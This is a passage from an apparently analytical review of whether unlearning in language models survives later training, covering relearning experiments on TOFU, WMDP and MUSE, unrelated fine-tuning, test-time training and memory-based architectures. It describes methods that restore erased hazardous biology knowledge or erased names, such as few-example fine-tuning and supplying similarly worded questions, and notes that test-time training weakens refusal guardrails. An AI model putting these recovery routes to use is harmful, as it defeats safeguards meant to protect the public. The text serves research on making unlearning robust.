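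The 88% figure is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical deployment update, since Deeb and Roger tried several training settings and reported the highest recovery. Failing to recover knowledge doesn't prove that it was removed. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent facts.

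### Recovery from loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrained unlearned models on data more loosely related to the erased knowledge. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, unlearn ten fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. They picked one book by each author, retrained the model on questions and answers that never mentioned that book, and counted how often it produced the book's title. One author had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". The unlearned model replaced the second title with an invented one, but after retraining on text that mentioned only the first, it gave "Le Petit Sultan" again.

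For Harry Potter, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the novels, trivia and fan discussions, then trained it on substitute text to make it unlearn this material. They retrained the unlearned model on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, and asked questions whose answer was Hermione Granger. On one question, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the retrained model gave the right name.

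In both tests, retraining recovered the missing words in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. On TOFU, the recovery rate fell once retraining passed 40 steps, however long the unlearning had lasted.

The Harry Potter result is hard to interpret because Llama-2-7B already knew the books from pretraining. If the forget set is only the fine-tuning text, a reference model would also know Hermione's name, so the name's return wouldn't count as recovery. The TOFU test doesn't have this problem because the authors in its dataset are fictitious. Hu and colleagues partly avoided it in another test by asking for exact wording. They made a model memorise an excerpt from one of the novels, unlearned the excerpt, and trained the model on general facts about three main characters. The model then reproduced more of the original wording, especially after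 unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO.

On WMDP, a language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after gradient ascent and 1 after NPO. Training on general public information, which contained no direct answers to the test questions, raised the gradient ascent score to 5.2 and the NPO score to 5.08. Some of this gain may again come from the model regaining general ability, since the unlearned model often wrote garbled text.

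Hu and colleagues also used artificial strings of common first names to study what makes retraining text effective. Llama-2-7B memorised the strings, some of which contained the pair "Anthony Mark". The researchers made the model unlearn strings of male names until it never produced the pair, then retrained it on the same strings cut off after "Anthony". The model began to produce "Mark" again, although the retraining text never contained it. The effect depended on how strongly the original training had linked the two names. After 17 steps of retraining, the pair returned in every test if it had originally appeared seven times, in 23% of tests if three times, and in none if once.

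They then varied the retraining text:

| Retraining text | Tests in which "Anthony Mark" returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No retraining | 0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that text works better if it is related to the forget set, but the table doesn't show which kind of relation matters. The Japanese text contained the key name and did no better than gibberish. The women's names included neither missing name but were the same kind of text as the erased strings, and they did about twice as well.

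### Topic or sentence form

Several of the same researchers then built *BLUR*, a benchmark about the overlap between forget and retain sets. Part of it combines a question about erased knowledge with an unrelated question in one prompt. When an unlearned model is asked about Harry Potter and another fantasy series together, it says much less about the other series than when asked about that series alone.

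Another part of *BLUR* provides retraining text at three levels of relevance to the erased topic. For Harry Potter, the most relevant text describes the character, the middle level covers wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant is lorem ipsum, meaningless Latin filler text. In the original results, more relevant text led to stronger recovery.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute this. They point out that the *BLUR* researchers trained for one full pass over each of the three texts, so the longer texts got more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so the ranking of the texts depends on when one measures recovery. When they gave every text the same number of steps, tested the model after each step and recorded the best score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, lorem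 ipsum did about as well as text about Harry Potter.

Taking the best score is a reasonable way to test whether knowledge can return at all, but a developer running an ordinary update doesn't stop at the step where recovery peaks. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how much of the original model's wording reappears in the same order. It can also rise when the model regains general ability, which may partly explain why filler text seemed to work.

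Yoon and colleagues argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. They measure how similar two sentences are in form with

similarity = 1 − (edits / length of the longer sentence)

where "edits" is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sentence into the other. "Born in Paris" becomes "born in Tunis" with three substitutions in 13 characters, so the similarity is 0.77.

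They tested the idea on TOFU by unlearning ten authors from Llama-2-7B-chat. The target questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. They compared two sets of retraining data:

- **Same topic:** other questions about the same ten authors, such as where each was born. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.23.
- **Same form:** questions asking for the full names of different authors. The average similarity was 0.45.

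They unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, a method that keeps the model close to the original on the retain set and pushes it away on the forget set. With all three, same-form data restored more names than same-topic data. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, same-topic data restored nothing, while same-form data brought names back within a few steps. SCRUB made the names disappear fastest, but same-form data restored them completely.

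One set of measurements shows how large the difference is. The last column gives results for the reference model, which was retrained on each set in turn.

| Retraining steps | Names restored, same topic | Names restored, same form | Reference model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The test covered only ten authors, so each name changes the score by about ten points. But the reference model produced none of the names, so their return is recovery in the strict sense.

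Yoon and colleagues trace the effect to the way the answers begin. Most start with nearly the same words, such as "The full name of the author is", before giving the name. Unlearning can raise the loss by making that shared opening unlikely, while leaving the model's knowledge of the names mostly intact. When the researchers supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time, more often than when it began the answer itself. The opening works like the shared gate in the toy example. Training on other authors' names makes it likely again, and the unlearned names return with it.

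### How far templates explain the result

TOFU is unusually favourable to this explanation because many of its questions have almost the same wording, while ordinary prose varies much more. The *BLUR* texts score between 0.18 and 0.22 for similarity to their target questions. Lorem ipsum, which is unrelated text in the same alphabet, scores about 0.18, most of the 0.23 that same-topic data scores. Yoon and colleagues argue that sentence form also explains the *BLUR* results, but their argument depends on similarity differences of a few hundredths.

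The same-topic data was also at a disadvantage because of the direction of its questions. They gave the author's name and asked for details, while the target questions gave details and asked for the name. Language models that learn a fact in one direction often can't state it in reverse.

Yoon and colleagues ran two further checks on knowledge from pretraining. In one, they unlearned Harry Potter trivia from Llama-2-7B, then compared retraining on *BLUR*'s text about Harry Potter with retraining on trivia questions about other fictional worlds. The *BLUR* text fully or partly answered five of the ten target questions but had little effect on the scores. The trivia about other worlds raised the scores a lot, sometimes above their level before unlearning. Recovery can't explain scores above that level, so the questions probably also taught the model to give better answers in general.

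The other check used WMDP, where the erased text is scientific articles and the test is a set of questions. Retraining on sentences copied from the articles, with the answers replaced by unrelated words, restored scores almost to their original level. Retraining on text in the form of the test questions restored them much less. This suggests that recovery depends on resemblance to the erased text rather than to the test. But the copied sentences kept some of the subject's terms, so they resembled the articles in topic as well as form.

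Deeb and Roger's results also show that retraining data can bring back erased knowledge without looking like the erased text. They made models unlearn facts written as prose, then retrained them on multiple-choice questions, which recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on pretraining knowledge. The retraining facts and the test facts had gone through the same unlearning, which may be enough of a connection for retraining on one set to bring back the other.

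The evidence that sentence form drives recovery is therefore strongest when the erased records follow a template, as customer records and question-and-answer files often do. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can search their data for an erased person's name, but a file of similarly worded questions about other people would pass the search and could still bring the name back. Rejecting every such file would block a lot of harmless work.

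The language-model experiments described here, including those Yoon and colleagues published in February 2026, used models from 2023 and 2024 with no more than about eight billion weights. The success rates could be quite different in current models.

### Varying the wording

If unlearning mostly targets a repeated template, varying the template should make it target the names instead. Yoon and colleagues call this variation syntactic diversification. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question in the forget set in different ways, removed rewrites that changed the meaning or were too alike, and ran unlearning on the remaining rewrites.

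After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten questions, same-form data no longer restored any names. When given the opening of the answer, the model completed it correctly 30% of the time after 25 steps and never at later checkpoints. Unlearning also took fewer steps, so it did less damage. On a scale from 0 to 1, average performance on the retain set was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning. Performance on real authors rose from 0.40 to 0.49, and general knowledge barely changed. Rewrites by the smaller Llama-3-8B worked nearly as well as those by GPT-4o.

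The method still leaves a model with a low retain score, and the test may have been too easy. Rewriting the questions reduced their similarity to the same-form data from 0.45 to 0.22, about the level of unrelated text, so retraining data that copied the new wordings could be more effective.

The wording of the original training text also affects unlearning. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned copies of three open models on facts about invented people, using one wording of each fact for some copies and three paraphrases for others. They then unlearned some of the facts and measured how much other knowledge the models kept as they lost the targeted facts. Training on paraphrases gave equal or better results in 44 of 48 comparisons.

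Unlearning was much harder when a passage mixed facts to erase with facts to keep, as a biography might. Wu and colleagues used a score on which 0.5 means that a model loses both kinds of fact at the same rate. With gradient ascent, Llama-2-7B scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on such passages, so unlearning was hardly selective. Writing each fact as a separate sentence within the passage raised the scores of the three models by 0.09 to 0.14. Erasing everything about a person, rather than scattered facts about many people, also helped.

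These results seem to conflict with Deeb and Roger's. A fact from pretraining has usually appeared in many wordings, so it should be easier to unlearn than one from a single round of fine-tuning, yet Deeb and Roger found that pretraining knowledge came back more easily. This may be because Wu and colleagues measured forgetting right after unlearning, while Deeb and Roger measured it after further training. Paraphrasing the training data may therefore improve forgetting measured right after unlearning without making it last.

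## Recovery during fine-tuning on unrelated tasks

Companies mostly update models on data unrelated to anything they have erased. A bank might fine-tune a chatbot on its own forms, or a school might use arithmetic exercises. These updates would be safe if erased knowledge came back only when the new data shared a topic or sentence template with it.

Wang and colleagues ran the closest published test of such updates. They developed a training method meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. As baselines, they used ordinary RMU and NPO without that method, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on unrelated tasks.

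### Six tasks, six separate runs

Wang and colleagues unlearned WMDP's biology material from Zephyr-7B, using Wikipedia text as the retain set. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model separately on each of six public datasets, none about hazardous biology, starting from the same unlearned weights each time. They ended each run when accuracy on the new task changed by less than 1% over consecutive passes through the data.

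The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, converted from the reported "forget quality", which is 1 minus accuracy. Guessing gives 25% accuracy.

| Fine-tuning task | Original model | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 32% | 48% |
| GSM8K: school mathematics problems | 63% | 59% | 53% |
| AGNews: sorting news articles by topic | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| SST-2: judging whether film reviews are positive | 63% | 58% | 53% |
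| WinoGrande: working out what a pronoun refers to | 63% | 58% | 52% |
| MNLI: deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 63% | 59% | 55% |
| QQP: deciding whether two questions mean the same | 63% | 59% | 53% |
| Average of the six tasks | 63% | 58% | 53% |

RMU lost most of its effect. Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model scored 31 points lower than the original model does after the same fine-tuning, and fine-tuning restored 26 of those points. WMDP has no reference model, but the original model can serve as a control. Its score didn't rise after fine-tuning on any of the tasks, so the tasks taught nothing that helps with the biology questions, and the unlearned model's gain must come from knowledge that was already in its weights. The gain can't be a general recovery of ability either, because RMU had lowered the MMLU score by less than one point.

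The figures for the six tasks are averages of accuracy measured a quarter of the way through each run, halfway through and at the end, so they don't show whether accuracy rose during a run. Wang and colleagues found that RMU's forgetting wore off quickly as training went on, so its accuracy at the end of a run was probably higher than its 58% average. The average could also miss a brief peak between measurements.

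The RMU model averaged 82.4% on the six tasks, against 82.5% for the original model, so a developer who measured only performance on the new task would have noticed nothing unusual.

NPO had unlearned less to begin with. Wang and colleagues chose the version that best preserved the model's other abilities, and it still answered 48% of the biology questions correctly, 15 points below the original model. Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks restored about 5 of those points. NPO looks more durable than RMU, but much of the knowledge was still in the model. One pass of training on 60 passages from the forget set raised its accuracy from 48% to 63%. Those passages could have taught some of the answers directly, though they are unlikely to cover most of a 1,273-question test.

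Wang and colleagues also include sample outputs. The unlearned models write strings of symbols before fine-tuning and fluent text about the erased subject afterwards. These samples add little evidence because the same continuation appears under two different prompts, probably through a copying mistake.

### News articles that came back word for word

The most complete recovery in the same paper occurred on MUSE, where Wang and colleagues used NPO to make a Llama-2-7B model forget BBC articles it had learned through fine-tuning. One score measures copying by how closely the model's continuation of an article's opening matches the real text. A second measures how well the model answers questions about the erased articles, and a third does the same for articles it was meant to keep. All three run from 0 to 100.

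| Stage or fine-tuning task | Copying of erased articles | Answers on erased articles | Answers on retained articles | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | – |
| After NPO | 2.5 | 40.8 | 36.3 | – |
| Then SST-2 | 3.6 | 44.1 | 38.8 | 97.2% |
| Then AGNews | 14.0 | 53.9 | 44.4 | 94.2% |
| Then MNLI | 32.5 | 48.6 | 46.5 | 85.2% |
| Then QQP | 33.5 | 54.2 | 45.9 | 93.0% |
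| Then GSM8K | 35.4 | 52.7 | 47.3 | 16.5% |
| Then WinoGrande | 57.3 | 65.0 | 54.4 | 67.4% |

After the model trained on WinoGrande, its copying score rose from 2.53 to 57.27, close to the 58.40 it had before unlearning. WinoGrande consists of short pronoun puzzles and contains no BBC articles, so the model could only have reproduced the articles' wording from what was left in its weights.

The other tasks restored much less, and SST-2 restored almost nothing. Tasks that restored more of the model's answers about retained articles also restored more copying, with only MNLI and QQP out of order. NPO had damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep, and fine-tuning seems to have reversed both the damage and the unlearning. After WinoGrande, the model was close to its original scores on all three measures.

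Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune a retrained model on the same tasks, so the smaller rises in the copying score are hard to judge. Even a model that had never seen the articles would match some of their wording, since news reports share many stock phrases. If NPO had pushed the score below that model's level, part of a rise from 2.5 to 14.0 could be the repair of excess damage, but this cannot explain a score of 57.

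On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, which used a different model, unlearning cut the copying score from 99.8 to 0, and fine-tuning never raised it above 9.7. The score for answering questions about the books rose from 0 to between 32 and 38, compared with 59.4 before unlearning. Some of that may again be repair, because the reference model could have learned parts of the plot in pretraining. WinoGrande, which had restored almost all the copied news, raised the copying score for the books only to 2.9. On Zephyr-7B, it was one of the two tasks that weakened NPO least. A developer therefore can't use these runs to label some tasks safe and others dangerous.

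### Ten "unrelated" examples

The claim that harmless fine-tuning undoes unlearning is often traced to Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), who reported in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restores most of the hazardous knowledge. They tested Zephyr-7B on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%. Ten examples raised the RMU model from 29.9% to 61.6% and an NPO model from 29.5% to 52.7%. For comparison, they also trained a model to refuse questions on the subject, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of safety training. Its score rose from 27.9% to 57.0%, so RMU was easier to undo than ordinary refusal training.

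Ten examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so recovery after training on them is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. But the examples weren't entirely unrelated to the test. They came from WMDP's biology retain set, which is built from general biology papers and excludes the papers and topics behind the test questions. For two of the three models, NPO and DPO, Łucki and colleagues had also turned the papers into multiple-choice questions, the format of the test.

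Later papers have mostly repeated the word "unrelated". Wang and colleagues cite the result as recovery after fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples, and other researchers cite it as showing that fine-tuning on unrelated tasks is enough for recovery. For RMU, the six-task runs support that broader claim better than the original experiment did, because film reviews and arithmetic are much further from biology than the original examples were.

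Łucki and colleagues fully recovered the knowledge from all three models by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the retain set. This result is harder to interpret than the one with ten examples, because a thousand biology questions might improve any model's performance on a biology test, and the comparison doesn't include the original model after the same training.

### Partial recovery

Wang and colleagues repeated the NPO experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlearning was much more thorough on this model, cutting accuracy on the biology questions from 72% to 27%. During fine-tuning on the same six tasks, average accuracy rose only to 39%, while the original model stayed at about 71%. Forget quality therefore fell from 0.73 to 0.61. No single task brought the average above 41%.

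This is good evidence that unrelated fine-tuning doesn't always restore what a model has unlearned. However, the contrast with Zephyr-7B is smaller when recovery is measured as a share of the accuracy that unlearning removed. After NPO, Llama-3 regained about a quarter of that accuracy and Zephyr-7B about a third. The thorough unlearning also lowered Llama-3's MMLU score from 62.4% to 56.8%.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found limited recovery too. They mainly studied a different weakness, which is that unlearned models often fail on harmless questions containing a word from the forget set. As a remedy, they tested adding random noise during unlearning. To see whether the knowledge would come back, they took models unlearned with RMU, NPO and several variants and fine-tuned them on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia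 articles, using the same training settings as Łucki and colleagues. Overall, the models stayed substantially below the original model's 64.5% on the biology questions, though those trained with noise generally recovered somewhat more than the others.

Wikitext may be an unusually weak test, because it was also the retain set during unlearning. The retain term had already trained these models to process Wikipedia text much as the original model does, and the original had probably seen a great deal of Wikipedia in pretraining. Such a model has little left to learn from more Wikipedia text, so its gradients are small and its weights change little. This doesn't contradict the earlier argument that retain data should be good at reversing unlearning, because that argument assumes that later training uses the same loss as the retain term. Here the retain term kept the model close to the original's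 activations or outputs, while the later fine-tuning trained it to predict the next word.

Another result from the same experiments shows that the models still had the knowledge. Dang and colleagues had unlearned biology and cybersecurity from the same models. Retraining the models only on erased cybersecurity passages also raised their accuracy on the biology questions, and retraining on the biology passages helped with cybersecurity. The two subjects have little in common except that they went through the same unlearning. That link may also explain why retraining on some erased facts brought back others in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

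### What could explain the differences

The unlearning method probably matters most. Łucki and colleagues found that RMU's shift in activations hides the knowledge without damaging it. They compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, then removed the difference as the RMU model answered. Its accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original's, with no change to the weights. The same procedure raised the NPO model's accuracy only to 45.1%. If RMU's effect depends on a fairly precise shift in a few early layers, almost any further training that disturbs those layers could weaken it. That would fit the nearly identical RMU results on six different tasks, though neither paper tests this directly.

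NPO seems to reach deeper into the model, which Łucki and colleagues call a sign of "deep unlearning". It also did more general damage in their experiments, cutting the MMLU score by six points, compared with one for RMU. Some of NPO's resistance to recovery may come from this broader disruption of the weights. In image classifiers, unlearned models whose weights had moved further from the original resisted recovery better, but nobody measured that distance for the language models compared here.

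The strength of the unlearning also affects the results. NPO unlearned Zephyr-7B only lightly, so that model could regain at most about 15 points, while the NPO model on Llama-3 could regain 44. Comparing the rises in points without the starting scores makes the lighter unlearning look more stable than it was.

The effect of the choice of model is less clear. Llama-3 and Zephyr-7B differ in training data and design, but Wang and colleagues also unlearned Llama-3 more strongly and didn't report RMU results for it. A fair comparison would unlearn both models to the same score with the same method, then give them the same updates.

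The amount of training doesn't explain the results by itself. Łucki and colleagues went through their ten examples three times, one example per step, for a total of 30 steps. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so one pass would take about 750 steps at the ten problems per step that Wang and colleagues used. Yet the 30 steps brought RMU to 61.6%, while the much longer mathematics run averaged 59%.

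A higher learning rate or training data closer to the erased material can make up for a shorter run. Łucki and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002, twice the maximum in Wang and colleagues' search range of 0.000001 to 0.0001. By the gradient formula, the first step's effect on the erased knowledge grows in proportion to the learning rate. The rates aren't strictly comparable, though, because Łucki and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, often at higher rates. Their biology examples were also much closer to the erased material than school mathematics, so each step may have had a larger effect.

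Dang and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikitext with the same learning rate and LoRA settings as Łucki and colleagues and saw much less recovery, which suggests that the data matters at least as much as the learning rate. The comparison isn't perfect, because Dang and colleagues trained their own unlearned models, whereas Łucki and colleagues downloaded the published RMU model.

The length of the runs might explain part of the pattern on MUSE. Wang and colleagues stopped each run when accuracy on the new task levelled off, so a task that the model learns quickly gets less training. The model regained the least copying after training on SST-2 and AGNews, where it reached 97% and 94% accuracy, and the most after WinoGrande, where it reached 67%. GSM8K doesn't fit, since the model did worst on it but regained only a moderate amount. With one run per task, some of the differences between tasks could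 also be due to chance.

### From one task to a stream of updates

A deployed model goes through many updates, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. In all of these experiments, the researchers went back to the unlearned model before every run, so the results can't show whether recovery accumulates. An NPO model that regains 5 points from a mathematics update might regain 5 more from the next update, regain nothing more, or lose the first 5 as new training overwrites them. If the kernel account is right, recovery can start slowly and speed up, so a small rise after one update would not reliably predict the rise after ten.

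The mix of data also differs. The model trains on a single task until it stops improving, and five of the six tasks require choosing among a few fixed answers. Maintenance data is more likely to combine small amounts of conversations, documents and corrections. The gradients from different kinds of data may partly cancel, which would move the weights less in any one direction. But varied data trains more of the model, and the training doesn't stop when accuracy on one task levels off.

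A varied stream of training data will also contain some text close to the erased subject. Ten biology examples in an update of 100,000 would be 0.01% of the data, and no reasonable filter would reject ordinary biology. Łucki and colleagues trained on their ten examples alone, so every training step changed the model in a similar direction. It is unknown whether ten such examples would have any effect when scattered through an update of that size.

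The control would also have to change. For a single narrow task, the original model is enough to show that the new data taught nothing about the erased subject. But recent web text could teach any model more biology, so if the stream includes it, the unlearned model should be compared with the reference model. An experiment on MUSE or TOFU could train both models on the six tasks in sequence, in several orders, and test them after each task.

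## Models that learn while in use: test-time training and online reinforcement learning

In the fine-tuning experiments described so far, someone chose the data before training began. Models that learn while in use get their data from their users. Test-time training updates the model on users' inputs, and online reinforcement learning updates it on their reactions to its answers. With test-time training, a developer also has no chance to test the updated model before it answers.

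### How test-time training works

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, wanted image classifiers to handle pictures unlike those they had trained on, such as blurred or noisy ones. Because new pictures arrive without labels, Sun and colleagues used self-supervised learning, in which the network trains on a task whose answers come from the picture itself. They turned each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network predict the angle.

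Their network has one set of shared layers that feeds two branches, one for naming the object and one for predicting the angle. Each new picture goes through these steps:

1. The program makes a batch of copies of the picture, cropped and flipped at random, and rotates them.
2. The network predicts the angles, and the program calculates the loss.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the shared layers to reduce that loss. In the standard version it takes ten steps.
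4. The network names the object, using the adjusted shared layers and the unchanged object branch.
5. The program either discards the adjusted weights or keeps them for the next picture.

Language models can use the same procedure with a different loss. The simplest is the next-token loss on the user's text, which also needs no labels. Another is a few-shot loss, where the model trains on several solved examples from the user before attempting a new one. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) does this with visual puzzles and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It takes a small number of gradient steps on LoRA weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

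Practice at judging an image's rotation can help a network name objects. Sun and colleagues proved for a simple type of model that such practice helps when the gradients of the two losses are correlated. The same kind of gradient alignment determines whether an update brings back erased knowledge. Test-time training is useful only if a step on one loss also improves performance on another task, and the developer can't easily limit that improvement to the knowledge the model is supposed to have.

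A few steps may be enough to recover unlearned knowledge. In the template experiments by Yoon and colleagues, most of the erased names returned after 23 steps, and Łucki and colleagues undid most of RMU's effect in 30. Those runs used their own data and learning rates, so they show only that test-time training's small number of steps does not guarantee safety.

### Resetting the weights or keeping them

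How far recovery can go depends on what happens in step 5. W₀ is the weights at release, and a session is the handling of one input or one conversation.

with a reset: weights at the end of session n = W₀ + change from session n

with carry-over: weights at the end of session n = W₀ + changes from sessions 1 to n

The toy model from earlier, with a stored value of 5 for the erased item and a shared gate cut to 0.1, illustrates the difference. Suppose the model takes one training step per session on the item whose correct output is 2.

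| Session | Erased output at the end, with a reset | Erased output at the end, with carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 3.38 |
| 3 | 2.30 | 4.03 |

A reset returns the erased output to 0.50 before each session, and no later session can go further than the first. With carry-over, each session starts where the last one ended.

Weight changes carried from one session to the next can also cancel out. If the item in the second session had a correct output of 0, the step would close the gate again and the erased output would fall from 2.30 to 1.38. Recovery is therefore fastest when many sessions push the weights in the same direction, as they might in a product whose users all work on one subject.

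Sun and colleagues' image experiments show that small weight changes can accumulate. Their online version takes only one training step per picture and carries the updated weights over to the next. They ran it on streams of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, each stream with a single type of corruption such as noise or blur. On many types, its accuracy was more than triple that of an ordinary classifier and was still rising near the end of the stream. On uncorrupted pictures, accuracy showed no visible trend. The updates accumulated when the stream contained something consistent to learn, though the model gained useful skill rather than recovering erased knowledge.

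Resetting a model to its released weights after each session doesn't prevent it from recovering erased knowledge during a session. If an input brings that knowledge back once, it will do so again for anyone who supplies it. But one user's session can't affect another's, and a developer who tests the released weights has tested the starting point of every session.

Resetting a model discards everything useful it learned while adapting. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a training penalty that restores essential knowledge a reset would otherwise erase, and tests it on image streams in which the same conditions return. If a developer used such a method on an unlearned model, the reset would be only partial, and the penalty might preserve unlearned knowledge that had come back during adaptation along with the useful changes.

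Developers of few-shot systems also choose whether to share updates across tasks. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* uses separate LoRA weights for each task by default, which has the same effect as resetting the model between tasks. A single set of LoRA weights trained on examples from many tasks did worse on the visual puzzles but better on BBH, so developers have a reason to share updates for some tasks.

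### Architectures that store context in their weights

Ordinary language models handle a long document through attention, which uses every earlier token, so the computation needed for each new token grows with the length of the text. Several recent designs instead compress the text into weights that change as the model processes it. These models update weights as part of normal use.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, put a small neural network inside a larger model to serve as long-term memory. The memory learns to associate pieces of text, and two rules govern its weights:

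new memory = (1 − α) × old memory + new momentum

new momentum = m × old momentum − step size × gradient of the memory's loss

The gradient is large when the incoming text differs from what the memory would predict, so surprising text leaves a stronger trace. Momentum spreads that trace over the text that follows. The model sets the forgetting gate α between 0 and 1 according to the input. If α stayed at 0.01, about 37% of a trace would remain after 100 updates and less than 1% after 500. Behrouz and colleagues use the term persistent memory for a separate group of parameters that encodes knowledge about the task and stays fixed during use.

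Deleting information from a memory of this kind requires resetting the momentum as well as the weights, because both hold information. If a developer restores the memory weights to an earlier state without clearing the momentum, the leftover momentum can keep changing them. With m fixed at 0.9, no forgetting and no new gradients, it would move the weights by a total of nine times its own size.

The Titans models had at most 760 million weights. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that missing code and under-specified design choices made their results difficult to reproduce.

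*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses the ordinary next-token loss instead of a special memory loss. The model takes one gradient step for about every 1,000 tokens it reads, using the average loss over those tokens. A document of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so any information about earlier text must come from the changed weights.

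Before release, Tandon and colleagues trained their model to predict well after these updates, whereas ordinary training optimizes a model to predict well without them. They simulated test-time training on each training document, then adjusted the starting weights so that the updated model would predict better. Their model, with three billion weights, matched a full-attention model in how prediction loss scaled with document length, and it ran 2.7 times as fast on 128,000 tokens.

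Several features of this design matter for unlearning, although Tandon and colleagues didn't study it:

- **Short questions trigger no update.** A typical WMDP or TOFU question is far shorter than 1,000 tokens, so a standard benchmark would test only the starting weights. Recovery that begins after several thousand tokens of reading would not appear in the score.
- **The model trains on its own output.** Once it has written a full batch of tokens, it takes a gradient step on them. If a long answer contains a fragment of erased knowledge, that step makes the fragment more likely.
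- **Most weights stay frozen.** Only the MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately) in the last quarter of the network change. In a version with 760 million weights, about 88 million change. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed, as a "safe" store for knowledge from pretraining.

Test-time training in this design freezes the early layers, so it can't reverse the changes RMU makes to a few of them, though the later layers might still learn to work around those changes. Unlearning that changed the last quarter of the network would be more exposed, because every long document starts rewriting those weights.

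The stored information is also imprecise. When Tandon and colleagues hid a short passkey in a text of 128,000 tokens, the full-attention model retrieved it 99% of the time and their model 6%. If a user pasted in an erased document, the weights would probably store its general content but not an exact copy. This gives some protection against relearning phone numbers or passages of copyrighted text, but less against relearning scientific knowledge. The stored content lasts only for the session, because the design starts each new document from the same weights.

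In *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), different parts of a model's memory update at different speeds. Fast parts soon lose what they learned, while slow parts hold knowledge for longer. An ordinary language model has only the two extremes, since attention responds to every token and the MLP weights never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues claim that a range of speeds helps because the parts form a loop, so that forgotten knowledge "can partially be recovered".

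This helps prevent accidental forgetting but makes deliberate deletion harder. If a developer erases a fact only from the fast memory, the slow memory may restore it. An unlearning method for such a model would have to remove the fact from every level where it might be stored. *Nested Learning* also treats an optimizer's momentum as a form of memory. Developers normally discard momentum when pretraining ends, but they have a reason to keep it if the model never stops training, and unlearning would then have to clear it too.

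### Test-time training on an unlearned model

A search of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026 found no experiment that applies test-time training to an unlearned model. *ST²U* (2026), short for "stateful test-time unlearning", has the closest title but describes a way to suppress chosen knowledge while a model generates text.

The closest evidence is about refusals. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that adapting models on the prompt alone weakened refusals in smaller models. It had little effect on the largest, but they had not tuned the settings separately for that size. Refusing to answer is different from not knowing the answer, but Łucki and colleagues found that RMU, an unlearning method, was easier to undo than refusal training. Models unlearned with RMU could therefore be at least as vulnerable to test-time training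 as refusal-trained models of similar size.

Earlier relearning results suggest that training on a prompt might also restore erased names. Training on the prompt alone resembles a test in which Hu and colleagues trained a model on strings of names cut off just before the erased one, and the missing name returned. Training on few-shot examples resembles training on the same-form data used by Yoon and colleagues. A user who wants an author's name might supply five similar questions about other authors, and almost exactly this kind of data restored erased names on TOFU. Neither comparison is exact, since the original experiments trained on more text than a single prompt would contain.

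Such an experiment would need to separate the effect of the weight update from the effect of the prompt, because erased knowledge can resurface within a conversation while the weights stay fixed. Pan and Wang (2026) showed this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*. They made two open models unlearn WMDP's biology material, asked them the test questions, then asked them to reconsider without saying whether their answers were right.

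| Model and unlearning method | First answer | After being asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 66.9% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 24.9% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 24.7% | 25.1% |

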